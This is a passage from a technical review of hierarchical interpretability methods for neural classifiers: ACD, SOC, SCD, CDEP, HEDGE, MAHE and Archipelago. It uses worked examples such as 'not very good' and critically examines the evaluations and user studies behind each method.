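Singh and colleagues call the priority in step 4 an interaction score and describe it as the difference between the scores of the candidate and the original group. The pseudocode in Singh (2022), in *Useful interpretability for real-world machine learning*, matches that description:

priority = score(group with new feature) − score(group)

The full interaction also subtracts the new feature's own score, so ACD's priority equals the full interaction plus that score. Murdoch and colleagues used the full interaction to test negation, and Jin and colleagues define the effect of combining two phrases in the same way. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, a 2021 review by Singh, Ha and Yu, is less clear. It describes subtracting the scores of "the original groups", which could mean the full interaction, but the later pseudocode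 still subtracts only one score.

The difference can change the tree. Suppose the scores in "very good fun" are 0 for "very", 2 for "good", 1.5 for "fun", 3 for "very good" and 3.5 for "good fun". If ACD starts from "good", "good fun" has a priority of 1.5 and "very good" has a priority of 1. ACD would select "good fun" first, although "good" and "fun" do not interact and "very" strengthens "good". A user who assumes that early merges mark strong interactions would wrongly conclude that "good" and "fun" interact strongly.

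Negation raises a further problem because the priority has a sign. In the earlier invented example, the model scored "not" at −1, "very" at 0, "good" at 2, "very good" at 3 and the whole phrase at −1. The prediction is negative, so a user might ask for evidence for the negative class, which reverses the signs. "Not" then scores highest and enters the tree first, followed by "not very" and then the whole phrase. "Very good" never appears, because adding "good" to "very" lowers the score for the negative class by 3.

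Singh's code has an option to rank scores by absolute value, which would fix this example. "Good" would then come first, followed by "very good", and "not" would join with a priority of 4. This is the tree that Singh and colleagues show when they introduce ACD. The priority would still include the new feature's own score, so "good fun" would still come before "very good".

None of this makes the scores in the tree wrong. If the tree shows the scores of two merged groups and of their union, a reader can subtract the groups' scores from the union's to recover the full interaction. But the joining rule influences which interactions the reader sees.

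### Diagnosing mistakes and shortcuts

Singh and colleagues demonstrated ACD on a film review that an LSTM had misclassified. The LSTM, trained on SST, had 86.2% accuracy. The review says that a great ensemble cast can't lift the film out of the ordinary. ACD correctly identified "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The score became positive only when the two phrases joined, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had wrongly learned a positive interaction between them.

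The tree locates the mistake at the last step, which a list of word scores could not do. But a positive total does not establish that the two phrases interact positively. If the first phrase scored 3 and the second −1, adding them would give 2 without any interaction. The network's mistake would then be that the second phrase did not override the first. To check for a positive interaction, one would have to subtract both phrase scores from the total.

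Their image example was a photograph of a hockey player that VGG-16 classified as "puck". ACD found separate patches on the puck and on the player's skates, both of which supported that class. As the patches grew, the score for "puck" rose clearly above the scores for the other leading classes only after the two had merged. Singh and colleagues infer that the network had learned to associate skates strongly with pucks. That association is reasonable for ImageNet, the photograph collection on which the network was trained, but it could cause errors elsewhere, for example with a puck on a shop shelf. A single photograph can't show how heavily the network relies on skates in general, but covering the skates in many such photographs would test this.

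Singh and colleagues also used the trees to summarise what the LSTM had learned overall. They ran ACD on every sentence in the SST validation set and averaged each phrase's score over all the trees where it appeared.

| Length in words | Among the most positive | Among the most negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "pleasurable", "glorious" | "grotesque", "sleep" |
| 3 | "great fun." | "quite bad." |
| 5 | "a delightful coming-of-age story." | "fat waste of time." |
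| 8 | "entertains by providing good, lively company." | "my reaction in a word: disappointment." |

The lengths count punctuation marks as words. The list reflects something specific to the training data, since "sleep" is an unremarkable word in most texts but rarely positive in a film review. The examples are the extremes, though, where almost any reasonable method should get the sign right. They are little evidence of how well ACD scores the many phrases in between, and it did poorly when Jin and colleagues later compared its scores with human ratings of all kinds of phrases.

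### The study with graduate students

To find out whether the explanations help people, Singh and colleagues surveyed eleven graduate students at their university who had all taken a machine-learning course. The survey covered SST, ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The students saw explanations from ACD, contextual decomposition, integrated gradients and occlusion.

In one task, participants had to identify the more accurate of two networks. Singh and colleagues made the worse network by copying the better one and randomly shuffling 25% of the copy's weights for SST and MNIST and 0.8% for ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 79.8% on SST, from 97.7% to 79.6% on MNIST, and from 42.8% to 32.3% on ImageNet.

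Each question showed both networks' explanations for two inputs. One network was right about the first input and the other about the second, so the students could not pick the network with more correct answers. They answered three questions for each combination of dataset and method, 36 in total.

In the other task, participants saw four explanations of the same prediction, one from each method, and ranked the explanations by how much each made them trust the network. They did this for three predictions from each of the three datasets. All nine predictions were correct and came from the better network.

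| Dataset | Choosing the better network | Ranking by trust |
|---|---|---|
| SST | ACD significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion, but not than contextual decomposition | ACD significantly above all three others (p < 0.005) |
| MNIST | ACD similar to the others | ACD significantly above occlusion only |
| ImageNet | Only ACD better than guessing, but its leads over the others not significant (p between 0.07 and 0.15) | ACD significantly above all three others (p < 0.005) |

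The comparison between ACD and contextual decomposition matters most here because it comes closest to isolating what the tree adds to the scores. In the first task, the tree brought no significant improvement on any dataset. But eleven students answering three questions each gave only 33 answers per method and dataset, too few to detect a modest benefit. Every student saw the same three sets of examples, which made the comparison between methods fairer but leaves open whether other examples would have given the same result. In their 2021 review, Singh and colleagues repeat that ACD "substantially outperforms" the other methods on ImageNet but leave out the p-values.

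The trust rankings are statistically much stronger but measure something less useful. On ImageNet, ACD's average rank was 3.5, where 4 is the best possible. All the predictions were correct, so more trust was always the right response, and a method that made every prediction look convincing would have done just as well. To test whether people trust a network to the right degree, a study would need to include wrong predictions and check that people trust those less.

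The students could probably also tell which explanations came from ACD. They read in the survey that some of the image explanations had an extra row showing groups of pixels at several levels of detail. They may have ranked the fuller display higher simply because it contained more information.

### Trees for altered digits

The last experiment tested how stable the trees are. An adversarial attack changes a network's prediction by altering the image in ways a person would barely notice. Singh and colleagues applied five published attacks to MNIST digits and compared the trees before and after.

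They ranked the pixels of each image by the order in which they joined the tree, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. An ACD tree explains the score for one class, so they did this for both the originally predicted class and the new one, and averaged the two correlations. As a baseline, they used the same clustering algorithm with occlusion scores. Each figure is an average over 100 randomly chosen predictions.

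| Attack | Correlation with ACD | Correlation with occlusion scores |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| DeepFool | 0.694 | 0.202 |
| Boundary | 0.684 | 0.155 |
| Gradient | 0.662 | 0.196 |
| FGSM | 0.590 | 0.131 |

The same clustering algorithm produced both columns, so the large gap must be due to the scores. This is good evidence that contextual decomposition gives more stable trees than occlusion, at least for small networks that classify digits.

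Singh and colleagues conclude that the trees capture "fundamental features of an image" and are largely immune to the noise that attacks exploit. Stable trees don't clearly support this, because the usual argument from stability to faithfulness assumes that similar inputs produce similar outputs, and these attacks were designed to change the output. In one example, a DeepFool attack changed the prediction for a handwritten 0 to a 6, but the two trees explaining the score for 0 remained very similar. A user looking at the order of the pixels would see little sign of whatever had changed in the network's computation to produce the new prediction.

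The trees might still be faithful, because the attack could have shifted many scores slightly without changing which pixels matter most. The correlation would not reflect such a shift, since it uses only the order in which pixels join. A faithful tree could then keep nearly the same shape while its scores changed. But an unfaithful method could pass the same test. An algorithm that ignored the network and added the inked pixels before the background would also produce very similar trees before and after each attack.

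## Scoring a phrase apart from its sentence, 2019 to 2020

Contextual decomposition and ACD are meant to isolate what a phrase contributes, but under both methods its score also depends on the rest of the sentence. Jin and colleagues object that this undermines the main use of a tree, which is to show how phrases combine. A reader measures the effect of combining two phrases by subtracting their scores from the score of the whole. If the score for "good" reflects a neighbouring "not", the subtraction removes some of the effect the reader wants to measure.

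### Two requirements for phrase scores

Jin and colleagues argue that a hierarchy needs scores with two properties. One, non-additivity, means that a phrase's score should not be the sum of its words' scores. This makes more sense as a ban on methods that force the score to equal the sum, since a literal reading would rule out correct scores for words that don't interact. Shapley values and integrated gradients fail this requirement, and contextual decomposition meets it.

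The other property is context independence, which requires that φ(p, x), the score of phrase p in sentence x, equal φ(p, x̃) for any other sentence x̃ that contains p. An interaction compares the joint score of two phrases with their separate scores, so Jin and colleagues argue that a phrase's own score must not change when a different phrase replaces its partner. Each phrase eventually joins the rest of the sentence as the tree grows, so they require its score to be independent of all the surrounding words.

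Both decomposition methods break this rule, contextual decomposition through its averaging and ACD through how it divides biases. In the earlier ACD example, the same phrase gets a β of 2.4 when the context supplies −3, but about 2.67 when it supplies −1. This example shows that the scores depend on context, but not how much they vary in a trained network.

The easiest way to score a phrase independently of its context is to give the network the phrase alone and read the output. Jin and colleagues call this Direct Feed. To show how it can go wrong, they trained an LSTM on ordinary film reviews and on isolated words with reversed labels. The network classified reviews as accurately as before, but the correlation between Direct Feed's phrase scores and human ratings fell from 0.56 to 0.09. A network's response to a fragment may therefore have little to do with how it handles the same words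 in a sentence.

### Replacing the neighbouring words

Jin and colleagues instead keep the phrase in a full sentence and vary the words around it. They define the N-context independent importance of a phrase as

φ(p, x) = E[ s(x₋δ; x̂δ) − s(x₋δ \ p; x̂δ) ]

Here δ stands for the neighbouring words within a distance of N, x₋δ is the sentence without them, and x̂δ is a set of replacements. The function s gives the network's logit, "\ p" means masking out the phrase, and E is the average over possible replacements. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting" with N = 1, one replaces "is" and "interesting" with other plausible words and measures how much masking "very" changes the output each time. If N covers the whole sentence, the score depends only on the phrase.

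The replacements could come from other sentences in the training data that contain the same phrase, but most long phrases occur only once. Jin and colleagues therefore trained a language model, a network that predicts missing words from the words around them, on the same text as the classifier. Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) uses it as follows:

1. Remove the words within distance N of the phrase.
2. Have the language model fill the gaps K times, taking into account the phrase and any words further away.
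3. Run the classifier on each new sentence, once with the phrase and once with padding tokens in its place.
4. Subtract the second output from the first, and average the K differences.

With the paper's settings of K = 20 and N = 10, each phrase takes 40 runs of the classifier. SOC needs only the classifier's outputs, so unlike contextual decomposition, it works without access to the model's weights.

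In the invented example, the model scored "very good" at 3 and "not very good" at −1. Suppose SOC scores "very good" within the full phrase, and the language model replaces "not" with a neutral word in 18 of 20 samples and samples "not" again in the other two. Masking "very good" lowers the output by 3 in the 18 neutral cases and doesn't change it in the other two, so the SOC score is 54/20 = 2.7. Plain occlusion gives 0 because it tests "very good" only after "not". A tree with SOC scores would therefore show the score falling from 2.7 to −1 when "not" is added, but a tree with occlusion scores would not.

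SOC varies the context but still replaces the phrase with padding tokens, which can leave an unnatural sentence. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) instead keeps the context and uses a language model to replace the removed word. The two ideas can be combined, but Jin and colleagues found no evidence that a second round of sampling improved their scores.

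### Sampling inside the network

Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) applies the same idea at each layer. It first runs the network on the K sampled sentences and records the input h to every nonlinear function σ. It then splits the network's values for the original sentence into β and γ as before, but at each nonlinear function it computes

β′ = average of [ σ(h) − σ(h − β) ] over the recorded inputs h

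Each term is the change in the function's output when the phrase's part is subtracted from the total. In the earlier ReLU example, the phrase contributed 2, and the 2018 rule gave it shares of 1, 1.5 and 2 in contexts of −3, −1 and +1. If those three contexts are the samples, the changes are 0, 1 and 2, and SCD gives the phrase their average, 1, regardless of the context in the actual sentence.

SCD treats the products in an LSTM in the same way. Transformers use a mechanism called attention, through which each word's representation depends on all the others. SCD does not decompose the softmax functions in these models. For short phrases, it also leaves part of the normalisation steps undecomposed, because this improved the results. SCD therefore keeps some hand-chosen rules that SOC avoids.

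### Correlations and trust rankings

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on LSTMs and on BERT, a transformer pre-trained on large amounts of text. The datasets were SST-2 (the two-class version of SST), Yelp reviews, and TACRED, where the task is to identify the relation between two people, places or organisations in a sentence. The BERT classifiers had 92% accuracy on SST-2 and 96% on Yelp.

They compared phrase scores with SST's human ratings, which they left out of the training data, and word scores with the coefficients of a linear model. GradSHAP, an additive method, combines integrated gradients with Shapley values. "Corpus samples" is a version of their method that takes contexts from the training data instead of a language model.

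| Method | SST-2 phrases, BERT | SST-2 phrases, LSTM | SST-2 words, BERT | Yelp words, BERT | TACRED words, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.663 | 0.565 | 0.627 | 0.697 | 0.798 |
| SCD | 0.602 | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.718 | 0.798 |
| GradSHAP | 0.599 | 0.540 | 0.507 | 0.579 | 0.297 |
| Direct Feed | 0.489 | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.388 | 0.199 |
| Corpus samples | 0.474 | 0.496 | 0.522 | 0.729 | 0.532 |
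| Occlusion | 0.408 | 0.490 | 0.223 | 0.378 | 0.765 |
| ACD | 0.370 | 0.186 | 0.305 | 0.301 | 0.203 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.307 | 0.473 | 0.233 | 0.265 | 0.005 |

On BERT, SOC clearly leads for phrases. On the LSTM, it is only 0.006 ahead of Direct Feed, which a few reversed labels can break. The low BERT figures for contextual decomposition depend partly on how Jin and colleagues adapted it, since the 2018 rules covered only LSTMs.

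On BERT, GradSHAP's phrase scores correlate with human ratings almost as well as SCD's, although GradSHAP fails both requirements. Adding up word scores can evidently match human phrase ratings fairly well, so a high phrase correlation is little evidence that a method captures interactions.

Both comparisons also favour context-independent scores, because neither the linear coefficients nor the human ratings depend on the surrounding sentence. The experiment shows that SOC estimates the general sentiment of phrases well, but this is different from explaining a prediction.

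Another result in the paper casts doubt on whether context dependence is the main weakness of the older methods. Jin and colleagues repeated the SST-2 comparison after averaging each word's and phrase's scores over all 2,210 test sentences, which should cancel out much of the influence of any one sentence. For words on BERT, contextual decomposition improved from 0.233 to 0.364, but SOC was still far ahead at 0.628. For phrases, the improvement was smaller, from 0.307 to 0.376, perhaps because few phrases occur often enough for averaging to matter.

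Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank explanations by how much each would make them trust the model. For BERT on SST-2, SOC ranked significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For an LSTM on TACRED, SCD ranked first, significantly above contextual decomposition and Direct Feed (p < 10⁻⁶). The SST-2 trees followed the dataset's parses, so differences in grouping cannot explain the SST-2 result. These rankings have the same weakness as those for ACD, because an incorrect explanation can also make people trust a model.

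The correlations rose with the number of samples K. They also rose at first with the size of the replaced context N, then levelled off, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that words rarely interact with distant ones. For the same N, sampling the context worked much better than filling it with padding tokens, which supports their decision to use a language model.

### General behaviour or this prediction?

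In the worked example, "very good" has a SOC score of 2.7 even though removing it from the sentence changes nothing. Jin and colleagues concede that context independence means "we study hierarchical explanation as a global explanation problem". A global explanation describes a model's average behaviour, whereas the trees are meant to explain single predictions.

They defend global scores by arguing that arranging them in a tree makes them useful for explaining single predictions. They cite the trust rankings and effects such as negation, which additive methods cannot show, and add that users can combine several kinds of explanation. The rankings are weak support, for the reason already given, and the comparison with additive methods doesn't rule out scores that are both non-additive and specific to the sentence.

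The structure of the tree is a better defence. As a group grows, fewer words remain for the language model to replace. At the top none remain, so the score is the difference between the output for the actual sentence and the output for a fully masked one. The scores in a SOC tree therefore move from general facts about words to a fact about this prediction. If "not" changes how the network handles "very good", the change appears at the step where "not" joins the group.

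The defence works less well when the important words are far apart. If a word at the start of a long review makes the network misread a phrase at the end, the phrase keeps its usual score, and the misreading appears only in a group that includes both and everything between them. The reader then has to guess which of the group's many words was responsible.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. If removing a word lowers the output by 3 in half of the sampled contexts and raises it by 3 in the other half, its SOC score is 0, the same score as a word the network ignores. *Less is More* (2025), which proposes an attribution method for images, similarly warns that averaging over sampled contexts can obscure strong effects when different contexts produce opposite responses.

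Some users, though, want to know how a model behaves in general. Jin and colleagues used high-scoring phrases to extract rules that their classifiers seemed to follow. In TACRED, for instance, "chief engineer of the" followed by an organisation's name counted as evidence that a person was one of its top members. Developers who want to correct a recurring fault in a model also need to know how it behaves on more than one sentence.

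### Using the scores to retrain a model

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, turned contextual decomposition into a training tool. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures only wrong predictions. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), adds a penalty for wrong explanations:

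loss = prediction loss + λ Σ |β(S) − target(S)|

The sum runs over groups of features S that the developer has chosen, β(S) is the group's score after a softmax, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A target of zero trains the network to ignore the group. β comes from an ordinary pass through the network, so CDEP doesn't have to compute the gradient of a gradient, a compute-heavy step that gradient-based penalties require.

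Most of the experiments used training data with a misleading cue and test data where the cue no longer helped.

| Training data | Misleading cue | Test accuracy without penalty | Test accuracy with CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Each digit has its own colour | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| Digits with a patch | Grey patch in a corner indicates the digit | 60.1% | 97.2% |
| SST | "text" or "video" added to each review | 56.6% | 75.4% |
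| SST | "the" only in one class, "a" only in the other | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| SST | "he" only in one class, "she" only in the other | 64.2% | 78.0% |

In the coloured-digit experiment, Rieger and colleagues penalised the scores of single pixels, because a single pixel carries only colour while a group of pixels can carry shape. The network trained this way reached an accuracy of 31.0%, which is poor but better than the 10% expected from guessing. Neither of the two gradient-based penalties in the comparison did better than guessing.

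They also trained a network to recognise skin cancer from photographs. About half of the benign images contained a coloured patch, such as a plaster, and none of the malignant ones did. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the F1 score, which combines the share of cancers detected with the share of cancer predictions that were correct, from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the images with patches out of the training data gave 0.59, so CDEP's gain over this much simpler remedy was small.

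Kennedy, Jin and others applied SOC to classifiers that label hate speech. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, found that BERT often flagged harmless sentences because they contained words such as "Muslim", "gay" or "black". They added this penalty to the loss:

α Σ [φ(w)]²

where w runs over the listed group names in a sentence, φ(w) is the word's SOC score, and α sets the strength. To save time, they cut the number of samples and the size of the context to 5 each. Even so, one pass through the training data took almost four times as long as without the penalty.

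SOC suits this purpose because the classifier should still use group names in combination with hostile words. Occluding "black" in a hateful sentence also measures its joint effect with the insults around it, so penalizing that score would tend to reduce the network's use of the combination. SOC measures the word's average effect across contexts, so penalizing the SOC score can in principle stop the network from treating the word itself as a sign of hate while letting it still use the combination.

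Kennedy and colleagues trained classifiers on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They tested the classifiers on Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the group names. They assumed none of the articles were hateful, so they counted any flagged article as a false alarm. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated most of the experiments.

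| Training method | F1 on Gab | Accuracy on articles | F1 on Gab, repeated | Accuracy on articles, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without penalty | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Penalty on plain occlusion | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

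In the original experiment, the stronger SOC penalty reduced false alarms about as much as deleting the group names did, while harming hate speech detection less. Its F1 score was 2.5 points higher than plain occlusion's, but scores varied by about that much between runs. The two penalties gave practically the same accuracy on the articles, 95.4%, for a classifier trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

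Purohit and colleagues got lower scores on Gab, but the weaker SOC penalty still improved on their own unpenalised BERT by about four points on both measures. On Stormfront, the SOC penalty lowered accuracy on the articles from 91.9% to 90.9%. On a new set of Twitter posts, plain occlusion beat SOC, with an F1 of 69.1 against 66.4. These penalties seem to help in some cases, but the experiments give little reason to think that sampling the context improves them.

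The method also depends on a complete list of group names. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* reports that the method's scores on a synthetic test of bias fell by about nine points when some names were missing.

 In that 2022 paper, the SOC penalty served as a baseline for a method that needs no list.

### What a successful penalty proves

If penalizing a score makes a model ignore a misleading cue, the score probably tracked the cue's influence, so training could reduce both together. But this is little evidence that the score had the right size, because when the target is zero, doubling every score and halving the penalty weight λ would leave the CDEP loss unchanged. Most of these penalties also pushed the scores of single words or image patches towards zero, so they hardly tested the phrase scores that people build hierarchies to get.

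Even the modest inference needs a control, because accuracy can rise for other reasons. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) studied networks that answer questions about images. Two methods of training the networks to rely on image regions that people consider relevant raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. With random regions instead, accuracy was 48.1% and 49.1%, so the choice of regions made no difference. The methods helped by stopping the networks from memorising which answers were common in the training data. Neither Rieger and colleagues nor Kennedy and colleagues report a control with random targets.

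A network can also satisfy the penalty without changing what it relies on. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a sentiment classifier to match its top-layer attention to words that people had marked as relevant. The match, scored from 0 to 100, rose from 35.6 to 78.6, but it stayed at about 58 when measured with DecompX, which traces contributions through all the layers. The classifier had apparently kept using other words in its lower layers, yet its average performance on unfamiliar reviews improved slightly.

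Contextual decomposition and SOC cover the whole network, which probably makes them harder to evade. But some of the evidence that the SOC penalty worked comes from SOC itself, such as the finding that "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of important words. The classifier's accuracy on news articles is better evidence because it measures behaviour directly. For the skin cancer network, Rieger and colleagues checked example images with a different attribution method, which also gave the patches less weight after training.

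Finally, a penalty can make a network insensitive to a cue at every training point without stopping it from responding to the cue at inputs between those points, as Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They also retested CDEP on the skin cancer images with a different, smaller network. Accuracy on benign images without a patch rose from 55.9% to 72.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 62.2%.

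## Cutting from the top and scoring groups alone, from 2020

SOC and SCD changed how a phrase is scored, but they don't specify which phrases belong in the tree. ACD chooses the phrases, but not by their interactions alone. Two methods from 2020, HEDGE and Archipelago, group features by their interactions alone, and both need only the model's outputs. HEDGE splits a text where the interaction is weakest. Archipelago finds the pairs of features that interact most strongly, whether or not they are adjacent, and merges pairs that overlap.

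### Cutting at the weakest point

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, introduced HEDGE, which is short for Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation. It starts with the whole text as one span, meaning an unbroken run of words, and then repeats these steps until only single words remain:

1. Consider every position at which any current span could be cut in two.
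2. For each position, compute the interaction between the two sides.
3. Make the cut with the lowest interaction.
4. Score the two new spans and add them to the tree.

For the second step, HEDGE uses the Shapley interaction index, which averages the interaction between two groups over different contexts:

φ(a, b) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {a, b}) − v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S ∪ {b}) + v(S) ]

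Here a and b are the spans on either side of the cut, M is the number of spans after the cut, and the sum runs over every set S of the other spans. The second bracket is the ordinary two-way interaction, measured while the spans in S are present. In HEDGE, v is the probability of the predicted class when padding tokens replace the missing words.

The number of sets S doubles with each additional span, so HEDGE considers only spans next to a and b. Chen and colleagues used two neighbours in their experiments. M is then 4, and S can contain neither neighbour (weight 1/3), only one of them (1/6 each) or both (1/3). Like ACD's search, this shortcut assumes that words interact mainly with nearby words.

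The interactions determine only where to cut. The score shown for each span comes from a separate and much simpler formula:

ψ(a) = output for the predicted class − highest output for any other class

Both outputs come from running the model on the span alone. With two classes, a span that gets a probability of 0.9 for the predicted class scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This method is close to Direct Feed and has the same weakness. The formula also doesn't subtract the output for an empty text, so if a model gives one class a higher output on padding alone, that difference affects every score.

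### One model, two trees

The invented scores for "not very good" show how much the direction of the search can matter. The interaction is 0 between "not" and "very", +1 between "very" and "good", and −3 between "not" and "good". A bottom-up method that joins the adjacent pair with the largest interaction joins "very" and "good", which gives (not)(very good).

A top-down method compares the two possible first cuts. There are no other spans yet, so each interaction is the score of the whole phrase minus the scores of the two sides.

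| First cut | Calculation | Interaction | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (not)(very good) | −1 − (−1) − 3 | −3 | "not" and "good" (−3) |
| (not very)(good) | −1 − (−1) − 2 | −2 | "not" and "good" (−3), "very" and "good" (+1) |

The second cut is weaker by size, so the top-down method produces (not very)(good). The table shows that this cut is weaker because it separates two interacting pairs whose effects have opposite signs and partly cancel. A cut with a low total can therefore break up more interactions than one with a high total.

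The two directions disagree here only if both methods ignore the sign of the interactions, and HEDGE doesn't. It explains the predicted class, which is negative here, so the signs reverse and the two cuts score +3 and +2. HEDGE would make the lower-scoring cut, (not very)(good), and the probabilities it actually uses rank the cuts in the same order. A bottom-up method that kept the signs would also join "not" and "very" first, since "very good" would now have an interaction of −1. For the positive class, both methods would produce (not)(very good). The model supports both trees, and the choice between them depends on the direction of the search or on the class being explained.

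HEDGE's tree would show scores of 0.46 for the whole phrase, 0.46 for "not very" and −0.76 for "good", where positive numbers favour the negative class. The score for "very good" would be −0.91, but that phrase isn't in the tree. Neither tree contains the strongest pair, "not" and "good", because the two words are not adjacent.

Chen and colleagues prefer to work from the top down because bottom-up methods accumulate errors. The bottom of the tree has many small spans, and the restriction to neighbours makes each interaction estimate less accurate. A bottom-up method builds everything else on these poor estimates. As evidence, they give an LSTM's prediction for "a waste of good performance". The bottom-up method joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step, but HEDGE found the phrase "waste of good", in which "waste" turns "good" negative, halfway down the tree.

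The argument is plausible, since HEDGE's first cut involves only two spans and so needs no approximation. But top-down errors also accumulate. After a bad first cut, no smaller group can contain words from both sides, whereas a bad first merge affects only the groups built from it. One sentence isn't enough to determine which kind of error does more damage, and nobody knows its correct tree.

### What the tests of HEDGE measured

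Chen and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% of words from each text and measured the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop suggests that the method found words the model relied on. One competing method was LIME, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and fits a linear model to the outputs.

| Method | SST, LSTM | SST, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, BERT |
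|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.411 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.450 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.060 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.335 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.384 | – | 0.495 | – |

HEDGE came first in every column, and also on a third type of network. But this test used only the bottom level of each tree, which contains single words. Every tree for a sentence has the same bottom level, so the figures would be identical if HEDGE had cut the text at random. They are therefore evidence only for the scoring formula on single words. When the test removed fewer words, leave-one-out sometimes did better than HEDGE, probably because leave-one-out selects words by nearly the same criterion that the test measures.

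A second test did involve phrases. Chen and colleagues took the highest-scoring span in each tree and put its words back into the sentence at random positions. They did this 100 times for each sentence and called the average drop in probability the cohesion score. The drop should be larger if the model uses the words of the phrase together. For LSTMs, HEDGE scored 0.020 on SST and ACD scored 0.015. On IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews, HEDGE scored 0.050 and ACD scored 0.038.

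HEDGE leads on SST by half a percentage point of probability. The comparison also doesn't control for span length, and scattering a longer span disturbs more of the sentence. Both methods sometimes selected very long spans, so the next experiment limited them to five words. For BERT, HEDGE's scores were 0.124 and 0.103, so the figures may reflect each model's sensitivity to word order more than the quality of the trees.

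In the last test, nine Amazon Mechanical Turk workers tried to guess an LSTM's predictions for 100 IMDB reviews. They saw each review and the word or phrase that a method ranked highest. Their guesses matched the model's predictions 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD. HEDGE's lead over LIME is small, and LIME scores only single words, which give annotators less information than a phrase of up to five words. The annotators never saw a tree, so the test didn't measure whether trees help people. When HEDGE explained BERT instead, their guesses matched 75% of the time, although BERT was the most accurate of the three models.

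The examples come closer to showing what a tree can add. In one positive review, BERT's tree separated out "not a bad" at the first step and gave the phrase a positive score. The LSTM classified the same review as negative, and its tree showed "bad" by itself, without "not", pulling the prediction down. This difference between the models would be hard to see in a list of word scores.

### Finding interactions before groups

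If a group must be an unbroken run of words, "not" and "good" in "not very good" can't be grouped without "very". An earlier method, Model-Agnostic Hierarchical Explanations (MAHE), doesn't have this restriction. Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Can I trust you more?* as an extension of LIME. MAHE runs the model on up to 5,000 altered copies of an input and trains a small neural network to imitate the outputs. Features with strong connections to the same unit in the small network are likely to interact, so MAHE uses the network's weights to find candidate sets to examine.

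MAHE then builds the explanation in levels, starting with LIME's scores for single features. Each further level adds one interaction, fitted to what the earlier scores leave unexplained. At each level, MAHE measures how well the explanation matches the model near the input. For the sentence "the film is really not so much bad as bland", word scores alone explained 62% of the variation in a sentiment LSTM's outputs. Adding an interaction between "not" and "bad" raised this to 75%, and another between "not", "bad" and "bland" raised it to 92%. HEDGE and ACD have no comparable measure of how much their trees leave out.

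Tsang and colleagues also asked 60 Mechanical Turk users to choose between explanations with and without an interaction. For 65% of 40 sentences, the majority preferred the explanation with an interaction (p = 0.029). This preference is modest and doesn't show that the interactions were correct. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions from the small network's weights comes with no guarantee.

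Overlapping groups also make scores ambiguous. MAHE can include both "not, bad" and "not, bad, bland", and any effect that depends only on the first two words fits equally well in either group, so different scores can give the same total. In 2020, Tsang and two colleagues cited this ambiguity as a reason to keep groups separate.

### Archipelago

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, presented Archipelago, named after its treatment of groups as islands. It scores a group by keeping that group, replacing everything else with the baseline, and subtracting the output for the baseline alone:

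φ(I) = f(group I from the input, baseline elsewhere) − f(baseline)

This gives 3 − 0 = 3 for "very good" in the worked example. Apart from the subtraction, this score is the same as the simple "build-up" score that Singh and colleagues compared with ACD.

To find the groups, Archipelago tests every pair of features for an interaction in two contexts, one where all the other features keep their actual values and one where the baseline replaces them all. It squares the interaction in each context, so that positive and negative ones count equally, and averages the squares. It then takes the strongest pairs and merges any that share a feature. Tsang and colleagues used the top three pairs for their text examples and the top five for images. The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features, so for images they used superpixels instead of single pixels.

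In the worked example, "not" and "good" have an interaction of −3 in both contexts, which gives a strength of 9. "Very" and "good" have a strength of 1, and "not" and "very" have 0. If a user keeps only the strongest pair, the groups are "not … good", with a score of −2, and "very", with 0. If the user keeps two pairs, both contain "good", so they merge into the whole phrase, with a score of −1.

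Archipelago produces a single set of groups rather than a tree. But keeping more pairs can only merge groups, so going through every possible number of pairs would produce a tree. Here the tree would join "not" and "good" first and then add "very". It would show the reversal that trees of adjacent words miss, but it would leave out "very good".

### Two axioms for group scores

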